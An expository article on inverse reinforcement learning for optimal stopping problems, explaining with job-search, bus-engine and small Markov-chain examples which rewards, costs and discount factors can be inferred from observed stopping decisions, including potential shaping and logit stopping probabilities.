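# Inverse reinforcement learning for optimal stopping: what observed stopping decisions reveal about the objective

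## What is an optimal stopping problem, and what does its inverse ask?

In an optimal stopping problem, a decision maker watches something that changes partly at random and repeatedly decides, based on what has happened so far, whether to wait or to stop and take what is on offer. A homeowner turns down bids in the hope of a better one, a job seeker decides which offer to accept, and a maintenance manager decides when an ageing engine has run long enough. Hill's *Knowing When to Stop*, an introduction for general readers, gives the example of a governor who must decide when to stop watching a hurricane and start evacuating.

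The forward problem is to find the best time to stop when the rewards are known. The inverse problem is to infer, from observed stopping decisions, which rewards, costs and time preferences would make those decisions optimal. It is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine learning task of inferring an objective from behaviour. The observer is whoever makes this inference.

### The forward problem

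The state s is everything about the present situation that is relevant to the decision, such as the current bid or the mileage on the engine. The transition law P gives the probabilities of the next state if the decision maker waits. The objective has three parts. The waiting reward g(s) is what the decision maker receives for continuing one step from s, and it is negative if waiting costs something. The stopping payoff G(s) is what the decision maker receives for stopping in s, and they receive nothing further after that. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period relative to this one.

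A stopping time, τ, is a rule for when to stop that uses only the present and the past. Kuchko (2025), in *DO-IQS*, a paper on learning stopping regions from recorded expert decisions, writes the value of following such a rule from state s as

V^τ(s) = E[ g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + … + γ^(τ−1) g(s_(τ−1)) + γ^τ G(s_τ) ],

where E averages over the random course of the states starting from s₀ = s. The value of the best rule, V(s), satisfies

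V = max{G, g + γPV},

where (PV)(s) is the expected value of V one step after s. In words, a state is worth the better of two things: the payoff for stopping there, or the reward for waiting plus the discounted worth of wherever waiting leads. The states where G is at least as large as g + γPV form the stopping region, and the rest form the continuation region.

Hill solves a small example by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. A player may roll a die up to a fixed number of times and wins the number showing when play stops. The last permitted roll is worth 3.5 on average. With two rolls left, the player should therefore keep a 4, 5 or 6 and reroll anything lower, which is worth 4.25 on average. With three rolls left, the player should keep only a 5 or 6, because rerolling is worth 4.25. Many stopping problems have no last decision to start from. V then appears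 on both sides of the equation, and solving the problem means finding the function V that satisfies it.

### One threshold, many objectives

Suppose a person is looking for work. One offer arrives per period, the offers are independent and uniform on [0,1], and a refused offer cannot be accepted later. The state is the current offer x, and accepting it gives a reward of G(x) = x. Waiting gives the same reward g in every period.

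Since the next offer does not depend on the present one, waiting is worth the same amount, R, whatever the person is holding. The best rule is therefore a threshold: accept x if it is at least R. To find R, look one offer ahead. With probability R the new offer falls below R and the person goes on waiting, which is worth R. With probability 1 − R the person accepts an offer that averages (1 + R)/2. The sum comes to (1 + R²)/2, so

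R = g + γ(1 + R²)/2.

If searching costs c per offer and the person does not discount, then g = −c and γ = 1, and the equation rearranges to c = (1 − R)²/2. A cost of 0.08, for example, gives a threshold of 0.6. In *Applications. Markov Models*, Ferguson derives this solution for selling a house, where the seller keeps looking until the expected improvement from one more bid no longer covers its cost. He also shows that letting the seller go back to earlier bids changes nothing, because a bid that was too low once stays too low.

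Looking one step ahead is not enough to decide whether to accept an offer of 0.5. Waiting exactly once and then taking whatever comes is worth −0.08 + 0.5 = 0.42, which is 0.08 less than accepting now. This difference is the waiting gain, h = g + γPG − G, which here is −0.08. The person should still refuse, because the one-step calculation leaves out the right to refuse the next offer too, and the best plan from this point is worth 0.6. The option value, W = V − G, is how much more the best plan is worth than stopping at once, which here is 0.1.

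Now run the problem backwards. An observer watches for a long time and finds that the person accepts every offer above 0.6 and refuses every offer below it. If the person does not discount, the cost per offer must be (1 − 0.6)²/2 = 0.08. But if searching is free and the person is merely impatient, g = 0 and the same equation gives γ = 2(0.6)/(1 + 0.36) = 0.88. One threshold fits both objectives exactly. It also fits every mixture of them, and some stranger ones, because putting R = 0.6 into the equation leaves a whole line of solutions, g = 0.6 − 0.68γ:

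| Discount factor γ | Waiting reward g | Threshold now | Threshold if every offer doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | −0.046 | 0.6 | 1.31 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.80 | +0.056 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The person in the bottom row cares nothing for the future and enjoys a period of job hunting as much as a job worth 0.6. These preferences are odd, but we could not rule them out however long we observed this labour market. This matters because all five people behave identically today but, as the last column shows, would behave differently if offers became twice as good.

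The line g = 0.6 − 0.68γ is the identified set, which contains all objectives that fit the observed behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. More observations of the same person in the same market make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but don't shorten the line. A quantity is point identified if it takes only one value across the identified set. Here the threshold and the option value are point identified. The option value is 0.6 − x for any offer x below 0.6 and zero above it. The search cost, the discount factor and the waiting gain are not point identified. At an offer of 0.5, for example, the waiting gain is −0.08 for the person who pays to search and about −0.06 for the one who is impatient.

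A normalization is an untestable assumption that picks one member of the identified set. Whether it is harmless depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. Choosing a unit is harmless. Doubling g and G together changes no decision, so the observer has to choose one, and setting G(x) = x measures the search cost in the same units as the offers. Setting γ = 1 is just as untestable from this person's decisions, but the table shows that it commits the observer to a forecast.

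### What the observer may see

The observer in the example had the richest kind of data, a complete stopping rule that specifies whether the decision maker stops in each state. Kuchko points out that many reward functions can produce the same rule, but the stopping region is unique, and knowing that region is enough for some safety applications.

Real records seldom show a clean boundary between stopping and continuing. The best-known example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studies Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. If Zurcher had followed a fixed mileage threshold, the chance of replacement would have been zero below it and one above it. The company's records instead show replacements at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust's explanation is that mileage was only one sign of an engine's condition and that Zurcher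 knew things the records omit, so his choices look random to someone who sees only mileage. Such an observer can learn a stopping probability for each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice*, a textbook chapter, builds on the bus study to develop models of repeated choice from these probabilities.

Sometimes the observer knows only when people stopped. Flinn and Heckman (1981), in *New Methods for Analyzing Structural Models of Labor Force Dynamics*, considered an observer who knows how long people stay unemployed. In their model, offers arrive at random, and the rate at which people leave unemployment is the arrival rate multiplied by the chance that an offer is acceptable. Durations alone identify only this product. Someone who averages one offer a week and accepts 40 percent of them finds work at the same rate as someone who averages one every two weeks and accepts 80 percent. Accepted wages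 help a good deal, because the lowest accepted wage in a large sample approaches the acceptance threshold. But they exclude the offers people turned down, so the observer must assume something about the shape of the wage distribution below the threshold. Even then, Flinn and Heckman could recover the search cost only by taking the interest rate as known, or vice versa.

In the sparsest case, the observer sees only the final choice and the truth it concerned. For example, an inspector tests samples from a batch until satisfied, then passes or rejects it. The state is the inspector's current belief that the batch is faulty, which the observer cannot see. The observer learns the verdict and, later, whether the batch was faulty, but not the test results or the number of tests. One environment is not enough to infer the objective from such data. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary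 and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems*, compare choices across several environments with different stopping costs, and give inequalities that hold exactly when some set of costs makes all the choices optimal.

### Where the question came from

The forward theory is much older than the inverse. Hill traces it from Arthur Cayley's 1875 strategy for buying lottery tickets, through Abraham Wald's wartime work on sequential testing, to Richard Bellman, who invented dynamic programming, the method behind the equation for V, shortly after the war. Bellman also did early work on the inverse question. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took an optimal policy and its constraints as given, looked for the criteria that lead to it, and solved some simple cases.

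The usual starting point for the inverse problem is Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper on control systems, which asked when a given linear control law is optimal for some quadratic cost. In a report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) extended the question to human operators, asking what criteria an operator would be satisfying if their performance were optimal. They recognized that almost any system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function if the choice of function is unrestricted, so they limited the definitions of optimality they would accept before starting to calculate.

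In economics, Rust observed that the large literature on equipment maintenance started from assumed costs and derived the best replacement policy, and described the bus study as solving the "inverse" problem of inferring the objective from observed replacements. Replacing an engine is not strictly stopping, because the bus returns to service with its mileage reset to zero, so the stopping payoff in this model has to include the value of running the new engine. Rust also encountered the same difficulty as in the job-offer example. In the version with a single mileage threshold, that threshold contains all the information about behaviour, so it can identify at most one cost parameter.

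Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form in machine learning, which is to find a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to learn skills from experts and to work out what natural systems are optimizing. They treated separately the case where the observer knows the entire policy and the more realistic one where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. In both cases they found that many rewards make the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case for stopping problems, g and G are zero everywhere, so waiting and stopping are always equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose from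 the identified set, but the observed behaviour does not determine that choice.

### Why stopping is the easier case

A general decision problem may have many actions, each with its own reward and its own effect on what happens next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent observations. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The observer sees a probability for each action in each state, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves n unknowns, one per state, however many actions there are.

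Stopping problems have two actions, so there are 2n rewards (g and G in every state) but only n stopping probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined, as in the general case. These missing numbers are easier to interpret in a stopping problem. In a general problem, every action leads to further states whose values are unknown, so the observer has to separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. Stopping ends the problem, so its value in state s is G(s), and an observer who knows G has a known value to compare with continuing in every state. If the observer also knows the discount factor, the transition law and the form of the randomness, no rewards remain undetermined.

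It also helps that the decision maker chooses only when to stop. Until then, the process follows a single transition law that the decision maker cannot change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that a policy for gathering evidence determines how many observations the decision maker collects but does not affect how likely each observation is.

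This counting assumes that the observer knows the probability of stopping in each state. If the stopping rule is deterministic, the observer learns only whether the decision maker stops or waits. g + γPV is larger than G where the decision maker waits and at most G where they stop, but the observer cannot tell the size of the difference from the decision.

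## Which objectives fit a stopping rule that is observed exactly?

Suppose the observer knows the transition law P, the discount factor γ, and exactly which states the decision maker stops in. This information does not determine the two unknown rewards in each state, but it does rule out many objectives. When the number of states is finite, a short formula identifies the objectives that fit the stopping rule.

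### One function instead of two

A decision maker who compares stopping with waiting cares only about the difference between them. To write the problem in terms of that difference, subtract G from both sides of V = max{G, g + γPV}. The left side becomes the option value, W = V − G. On the right, stopping becomes 0 and waiting becomes g + γPV − G. Since V = G + W,

g + γPV − G = (g + γPG − G) + γPW = h + γPW,

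so the equation is now

W = max{0, h + γPW}.

The two reward functions now appear only through the waiting gain h. If γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, because applying the right side to two different candidates for W always brings them closer together. So h determines W and therefore where the decision maker stops, which is wherever h + γPW is zero or less. Ties count as stopping, as in Kuchko's definition of the stopping region.

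For the job seeker who pays 0.08 per offer and does not discount, h(x) = 0.42 − x. The right to refuse later offers adds 0.18, the average of max{0, 0.6 − x′} over the next offer x′. Adding this to h(x) gives 0.6 − x, the option value found earlier.

Ross (1969), in *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, used the same device in continuous time. The decision maker receives f(x) on stopping and incurs a cost c(x) per unit of time until then. Ross calculated the rate α(x) at which f is expected to change and replaced the problem with one in which the reward is zero for stopping and α − c per unit of time for waiting. In the lecture notes *Optimal stopping*, Mahajan (2024) applies the reduction to problems with costs and a deadline. Mahajan distinguishes the benefit of delaying by exactly one step, which corresponds to h, from the benefit of delaying and then acting optimally, which corresponds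 to h + γPW.

### Potential shaping

Many pairs of g and G share the same h. Take any function φ of the state, add φ to the stopping payoff, and add φ − γPφ to the waiting reward. The new waiting gain is

(g + φ − γPφ) + γP(G + φ) − (G + φ) = g + γPG − G = h.

Adding φ(now) − γφ(next) to the reward for each step of waiting, and φ(now) to the reward for stopping, raises V by φ in every state and changes no decision. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only φ at the starting state. The decision maker receives this amount no matter when they stop.

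This operation is potential shaping, and φ is the potential, up to a change of sign. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that adding the difference in an arbitrary potential to the reward for each move between states does not change the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add that the potential must be zero in any state where the problem has ended. G therefore has to change along with g, because stopping is a move from s to an end state with zero potential, and the difference in potential is not zero.

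Any two objectives with the same h are related by shaping. If φ is the difference between their stopping payoffs, the difference between their waiting rewards must be φ − γPφ. Choosing φ = −G makes the stopping payoff zero and the waiting reward equal to h. Choosing φ = −(I − γP)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix, makes the waiting reward zero, so only the stopping payoff remains. Someone who seems to enjoy waiting therefore behaves exactly like someone who is indifferent to waiting but dislikes what they would get by stopping.

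### The exact condition

What remains is to find which functions h fit. Let D be the observed stopping region and C the continuation region. Let P_CC be the block of P with the probabilities of moving from one continuation state to another, and P_DC the block with the probabilities of moving from a stopping state to a continuation state, if the decision maker were to wait there. Then h fits the observed rule if and only if there is a vector w, with a positive entry for every state in C, such that

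h on C equals (I − γP_CC)w, and

h on D is at most −γP_DC w.

Every fitting h meets the condition. The option value w on C is positive because the decision maker strictly prefers to wait there, and the option value on D is zero. On C, the equation for W therefore becomes w = h + γP_CC w, which is the first line. On D, waiting is no better than stopping, so h + γP_DC w is at most zero, which is the second line. Conversely, if h and a positive w satisfy both lines, then the W that equals w on C and zero on D solves W = max{0, h + γPW}. This equation has only one solution, so W is the true option value and the decision maker stops exactly on D.

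In the first line, the waiting gain h equals the option's current value, w, minus its expected discounted value one step later, γP_CC w. So h is positive where the option loses value over the step, and can be negative where the step leads to states in which the option is worth much more. Solving for w gives w = (I − γP_CC)⁻¹h, the expected discounted total of the waiting gains collected before the process first enters D. This total must be positive from every state in C, although individual gains need not be.

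In the second line, γP_DC w is the expected discounted gain from returning to the continuation region after waiting in a stopping state. The waiting gain in that state must be negative enough to cancel it.

The condition allows any positive w and any h on D below the limit, so many objectives fit the same stopping rule. Every stopping region D also fits some objective, because setting w = 1 throughout C always produces one. One such objective gives a reward of −1 for every departure from the observed rule and 0 otherwise. More generally, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy in any environment is optimal for some reward function. An observer who allows every possible reward function therefore cannot use an exact stopping rule to test whether someone is behaving optimally.

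With n states there are 2ⁿ possible stopping regions, and each waiting gain h produces exactly one of them. This divides the space of waiting gains into 2ⁿ cones, which are sets that contain every positive multiple of their members. Observing the rule perfectly identifies the cone that contains h, but not where h lies within it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same geometry for general decision problems, where fixing the scale of the rewards reduces the cone to a bounded shape with flat sides.

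In the job-offer example, by contrast, the option value was point identified because the observer assumed that accepting an offer of x gave x and that every period of waiting gave the same reward. Offers also varied continuously, so the person was exactly indifferent at the threshold of 0.6, which gave the observer an equation instead of an inequality. Kruse and Strack (2014), in *An inverse optimal stopping problem for diffusion processes*, obtain uniqueness in a similar setting. They take the payoff as known and look for an extra payment, depending only on the date, that makes a given stopping time optimal. Under regularity and monotonicity conditions, such a payment exists exactly when the decision maker stops on first reaching a barrier that may move over time. The payment is then unique up to a constant that doesn't affect any decision. Here too, the observer has one indifference point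 and one unknown number for each date.

### A chain with three states

Take three states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting in state 1 leads to state 1 or 2, waiting in state 2 leads to state 1 or 3, and waiting in state 3 leads to state 2 or 3, each with probability 1/2. The observer sees a person wait in states 1 and 2 and stop in state 3. To settle the shaping, set G = 0, so that the waiting reward equals h. The condition becomes

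h₁ = 0.55w₁ − 0.45w₂, h₂ = w₂ − 0.45w₁, h₃ ≤ −0.45w₂,

for some positive w₁ and w₂. Three people who would all behave as observed are:

| Person | Option value in states 1 and 2 | h in state 1 | h in state 2 | h in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | at most −0.45 |
| Ben | 4 and 1 | 1.75 | −0.80 | at most −0.45 |
| Cleo | 1 and 2 | −0.35 | 1.55 | at most −0.90 |

Ana gains from each step of waiting in states 1 and 2. Ben loses 0.80 by waiting in state 2 but still waits, because half the time the step takes him back to state 1, where his option is worth 4. After discounting, that chance is worth 0.9 × 1/2 × 4 = 1.80, which leaves him 1.00 ahead. So waiting in state 2 does not show that a person gains from the next step itself. Cleo does the reverse and accepts a loss in state 1 to reach state 2.

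Eliminating w₁ and w₂ leaves the requirement that h₁ + 0.45h₂ and 0.45h₁ + 0.55h₂ are both positive. The observer therefore learns that either continuation state can have a negative waiting gain, but not both.

Suppose that waiting in state 2 always leads to state 3, while the rewards stay the same. State 3 is still a place to stop, so waiting in state 2 earns only that step's reward. Ana would wait there and collect 0.55. Ben would stop because he can no longer return to state 1. Even with unlimited data from the original chain, the observer could not have known whether they were watching Ana or Ben.

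Ana and Ben are not related by shaping, because their waiting gains differ. They illustrate Cao and colleagues' point that, for a fixed transition law, shaping does not produce every reward that fits a given policy. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, without further assumptions about the decision problem, shaping and rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The two results are compatible because this guarantee must hold under every transition law, and one change to state 2 was enough to make Ana's and Ben's decisions differ.

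Shaping is safe under every transition law if the observer records the shaped reward for each move separately, but not if the observer keeps only the average for each state. If Ben's h₃ is exactly −0.45, for example, shaping can turn his objective into one with zero waiting cost in every state and stopping costs of 4 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3. An observer who applies those numbers to the altered chain, where every move from state 2 goes to state 3, will predict that Ben waits in state 2, since he could then stop in state 3 at zero cost. But the zero for waiting in state 2 was an average of +1.80 for moving to state 1 and −1.80 for moving to state 3. In the altered chain the reward for waiting there is −1.80, so Ben stops, as before.

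### The inequalities for general decision problems

Ng and Russell gave the corresponding condition for problems with any number of actions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the reward R depends only on the state, and labelled the actions so that the observed policy takes action a₁ in every state. Then R fits if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

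in every state, where P_a is the transition law under action a. The proof, which Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out step by step, takes two moves. The value of following the observed policy forever is (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. The decision maker receives R(s) in state s whatever they do there, so it cancels from the comparison between actions, and all that remains is that a₁ must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

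The stopping condition has the same structure. With w eliminated, it requires (I − γP_CC)⁻¹h to be positive on C and h + γP_DC(I − γP_CC)⁻¹h to be at most zero on D. An inverse matrix gives the value of following the observed rule, and one inequality per state compares that rule with the alternative. But a reward that depends only on the state would be an odd assumption for stopping, because it would make g equal to G. A job seeker would then receive the full worth of a job just for holding the offer. In stopping problems the two rewards must differ, so they do not cancel.

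Which objectives fit also depends on how ties are treated. Ng and Russell's inequalities allow equality, so R = 0 always satisfies them. If ties mean stopping, h = 0 implies stopping everywhere, and a single observed decision to wait rules it out. If ties can go either way, "positive" in the condition on w becomes "not negative", and h = 0 fits every rule again. The decision-maker need not be indifferent to the outcome for h to be 0. For example, a gambler who plays a fair game for free, does not discount, and keeps their winnings on leaving has h = 0 in every state, and every time to leave is equally good.

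Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call conditions like Ng and Russell's implicit, because they test a proposed reward, and contrast them with explicit formulas that generate all the fitting rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses an explicit formula for discounted problems: choose any value function V, give the observed action the reward V − γPV, with P the transition law for that action, and give each other action its own version of this reward less a penalty. For stopping problems this becomes

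- on C: g = V − γPV and G = V − w, with w positive;
- on D: G = V and g = V − γPV − u, with u zero or positive.

The 2n unknown rewards thus consist of n values that the rule does not restrict and n penalties for which it gives only the sign. The observer could hope to learn the sizes of those penalties from stopping probabilities.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, presents a version of Ng and Russell's widest-margin remedy that looks for the smallest reward weights under which each observed action beats its alternative by at least 1. In the three-state chain with G = 0, if every observed action must meet this margin, waiting rewards of about 0.31, 0.38 and −1.45 have the smallest sum of squares. These rewards resemble Ana's objective and would lead us to predict that Ben waits in the altered chain.

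### Reading the sign of the waiting gain

The observer knows that h is never positive in the stopping region, because otherwise waiting one step and then stopping would beat stopping at once. At stopping states that can lead back to the continuation region, h is strictly negative. *Reflected Optimal Stopping with a Max-Type Payoff* (2026) gives the continuous-time version, in which the running cost plus the interest lost on the payoff must be at least the payoff's expected rate of growth in the stopping region. The payoff in that paper is the larger of two quantities, so it has a kink where they are equal, and the inequality applies in this form only away from the kink.

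The waiting gain h must be positive in at least one state of the continuation region. In the state where the option value w is largest, a step cannot increase that value, and discounting reduces it, so h must make up the difference. The observer does not know which state has the largest w unless there is only one candidate.

Mahajan's example of choosing the best of 100 candidates shows how low h can be when waiting is right. The candidates appear in random order, the employer must accept or reject each one on the spot, and only hiring the best of all counts as success. Suppose the 20th is the best so far. Hiring that person succeeds with probability 0.20. Seeing one more candidate and then stopping succeeds with probability 0.01, since the 21st would have to be the best of all. The waiting gain h is therefore −0.19, yet the employer should reject the 20th candidate, because the best plan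 from there succeeds with probability about 0.37.

The region does give the sign of h in every state in the monotone case, where the waiting gain h, once it has fallen to zero or below, stays there however the process develops. The best rule is then to stop as soon as h is not positive. Christensen and Irle (2017), in *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems*, explain this result by splitting the payoff into accumulated waiting gains and a fair game. The choice of stopping time cannot change the expected result of the fair game, so the decision maker should continue while the waiting gains are positive and then stop.

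In the job seeker example, if earlier offers remain open, the state is the best offer so far, m, which never falls. The waiting gain is then (1 − m)²/2 − 0.08, which is +0.045 at m = 0.5 and changes sign exactly at the threshold of 0.6. If refused offers disappear, the threshold is the same, but the waiting gain at 0.5 is −0.08. Two people with the same search cost and acceptance rule can therefore have waiting gains of opposite sign when facing the same offer of 0.5.

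The monotone case requires that a process left running in D never return to C, so an observer who knows the transition law can sometimes reject it. The three-state chain violates this condition because state 3 can lead back to state 2. Satisfying the condition would not prove the monotone case, because h could still be negative somewhere in C.

The shape of the stopping region also doesn't determine the shape of h. Mahajan proves that if the waiting gain falls as the state rises, and higher states tend to lead to higher states, the decision maker stops above some threshold. Ana's example shows that the converse is false. Her rule has a threshold, and higher states in her chain tend to lead to higher ones, but her waiting gain rises between states 1 and 2.

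### States nobody reaches

The reduction implies Kuchko's observation that the stopping region is unique even though the rewards are not. Each h determines one W, and each W determines one region. Ana, Ben and Cleo have different objectives but the same stopping region.

However, the observer must see the whole rule to know the region. Because the process ends when it first enters D, records cover only those stopping states where a process begins or which it can reach directly from C. A safety driver who always brakes five metres from an obstacle leaves no record of what they would do at one metre. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) finds that efficiently learning the full set of fitting rewards requires knowing which actions the expert would take in every state.

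A longer chain shows what is lost. It has a state 4, and waiting in state 3 leads to state 2 or 4 with equal probability. A person who starts in state 1 stops in state 3 and never reaches state 4, so the observer cannot tell whether they would stop there. The waiting gain in state 4 can take any value, provided that h₃ is at most −0.45(w₂ + W₄), where W₄ is the option value in state 4. If waiting in state 4 would be very attractive, waiting in state 3 must be unpleasant enough that the person does not try to reach state 4. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that rewards in unvisited states can take any value, though the rewards for moves leading to those states may have to compensate.

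Records that end at stopping also don't show what would have happened next. The condition on D depends on P_DC, the chance of returning to the continuation region after waiting in a stopping state. Someone who always stops in those states never generates that transition, so the observer has to learn P_DC from another source, such as engines that a different manager kept running.

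## What more does random stopping reveal?

An exact stopping rule doesn't reveal how much better waiting is than stopping. When choices vary, as Zurcher's did, the frequency of stopping indicates the size of the difference. Someone who almost never stops in a state presumably has more to gain by waiting there than someone who stops half the time. To calculate the difference from the frequency, the observer needs a model of why the choices vary. Econometrics and machine learning use different models that lead to the same formula.

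### Hidden payoffs or a taste for randomness

Econometricians attribute the variation to payoff shocks. In each period the decision maker receives G + ε₁ for stopping or g + ε₀ for waiting, and sees both shocks before choosing. The observer doesn't see them. In Rust's study the shocks stand for whatever Zurcher knew about a bus besides its mileage. Each period's shocks are independent of earlier ones and follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with mean zero and scale λ. A larger λ makes choices noisier.

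Let V(s) now be the value of being in state s before the shocks arrive. The decision maker stops when G + ε₁ is at least g + γPV + ε₀. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution, so the probability of stopping is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((g + γPV − G)/λ)).

This is the logit stopping rule. If waiting and stopping are equally good, p is 0.5. If waiting is better by λ, p is 0.27, and if it is better by 3λ, p is 0.05. The expected value of the better option is

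V = λ log( exp(G/λ) + exp((g + γPV)/λ) ),

which replaces the equation V = max{G, g + γPV} for exact rules.

The machine learning model, entropy regularization, has no shocks. The decision maker chooses the probability p directly and receives a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the choice, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero for a certain choice and largest for a coin toss. The decision maker therefore maximizes

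pG + (1 − p)(g + γPV) + λ × entropy.

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives g + γPV − G = λ log((1 − p)/p), which is the logit rule again. Substituting that p back into the objective gives the same equation for V. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models imply the same distribution of states and choices, so we cannot tell from these records whether Zurcher was responding to hidden information or liked to be unpredictable. The scale of the economists' shocks is called the temperature in machine learning (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

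Ordinary optimal stopping gives no reason to randomize. *Exploratory Optimal Stopping* (2024) proves that, in continuous time, allowing random stopping times doesn't raise the optimal value, and that a decision maker who may randomize will still use the best stopping time if it is unique. The paper therefore adds an entropy bonus, as does *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models* (2026). This bonus depends on the probability of having already stopped, and peaks when that probability is about 0.37. It does not lead to the logit rule, and the formulas below do not apply.

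### From stopping probabilities to the waiting gain

The logit rule can also be written p = exp((G − V)/λ). Taking logarithms gives

V = G − λ log p.

The option value W = V − G is therefore −λ log p, which the observer can compute from the stopping probability p. It is 0.7λ for someone who stops half the time and 4.6λ for someone who stops once in a hundred visits.

To find the waiting gain h, start from g + γPV − G = λ log((1 − p)/p) and replace V with G − λ log p. The left side becomes g + γPG − G − γλP log p, and the first three terms are h. So

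h = λ log((1 − p)/p) + γλP log p.

The first term is the total advantage of waiting over stopping. The second term, which is never positive, removes the part of that advantage that comes from being able to choose again next period. If the observer knows γ, P and λ, everything on the right-hand side is known, so h is point identified in every state, whereas with an exact rule the same knowledge yielded only inequalities.

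Ana and Ben, who behaved identically in the three-state chain, now differ. Keep G = 0 and γ = 0.9, let h be −1 in state 3 for both of them, and add noise with λ = 0.5. Solving the equation for V gives these stopping probabilities:

| Person | h in states 1, 2 and 3 | Stops in state 1 | Stops in state 2 | Stops in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10, 0.55, −1 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 66% |
| Ben | 1.75, −0.80, −1 | 0.02% | 8.8% | 68% |

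In state 2, Ana and Ben stop about equally often, although Ana gains from the next step and Ben loses. But Ben stops only about once in 4,200 visits to state 1, so his option there must be worth about 4.2, and half the moves from state 2 lead to state 1. The term γλP log p accounts for this. With it included, the estimated gain from the next step is −0.80 for Ben and +0.55 for Ana.

Random stopping also lets the process reach states that it would never visit under an exact rule. Under the logit rule every choice has a positive probability, so the process sometimes continues through states where the decision maker usually stops. Ana waits on a third of her visits to state 3, and these visits show where waiting there leads. Each record still ends at the first stop, so the observer needs many records rather than one long one.

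Doubling g, G and λ together leaves every stopping probability unchanged, so setting λ = 1 may only be a choice to measure rewards in units of the noise. But using λ = 1 to compare two people's rewards assumes that their choices are equally noisy. If one of them stops with probabilities closer to one half, that person may care less about the outcome or may have noisier choices.

### One free number per state

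Knowing h does not settle g and G. Cao and colleagues state the remaining ambiguity exactly, for any number of actions. Their Theorem 1 takes a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, a discount factor below 1, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function then makes π the optimal entropy-regularized policy and v its value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ(P_a v)(s),

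where P_a is the transition law under action a. Any value function can thus be paired with any such policy. The proof rearranges the logit rule, which makes the log-probability of an action proportional to the reward for that action, plus the discounted value of where it leads, minus the value of the present state.

In a stopping problem, nothing follows a stop, so the last term is zero for stopping. With V as the arbitrary function, the theorem gives

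G = V + λ log p and g = V − γPV + λ log(1 − p).

For exact rules, the corresponding formulas contained penalties of known sign but unknown size. With random stopping, the penalty is −λ log p for stopping and −λ log(1 − p) for waiting. The n values of V, one per state, remain free. Choosing V is equivalent to choosing G, after which g must equal h + G − γPG, so the choice determines how h is split between the two rewards. All objectives that fit the stopping behavior are related by potential shaping, which was not true for exact rules.

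Cao and colleagues note that the economists Magnac and Thesmar published a similar result in 2002 with a different source of randomness. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the theorem for problems with a deadline and rewards that may change over time. In these problems, each state has one free number at each date.

Theorem 1 assumes a finite number of states, which excludes the job seeker whose offers could be any number between 0 and 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, for problems with a fixed last date and bounded rewards. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping, apart from differences in situations that arise with probability zero.

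The smallest possible example has one state. Suppose a person has a standing job offer that never changes, and accepts it with probability 0.2 each month. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Waiting always leads back to the same state, so

h = log(0.8/0.2) + 0.9 log 0.2 = 1.386 − 1.448 = −0.062.

If the job is worth G = 0, the waiting reward is g = −0.062, and the person slightly dislikes waiting. If the job is worth G = 10, then g = −0.062 + 10 − 9 = 0.938, and the person enjoys each month of waiting. In both cases the person accepts with probability 0.2 every month, so even with unlimited data and a known noise distribution, the observer cannot tell whether the person likes waiting.

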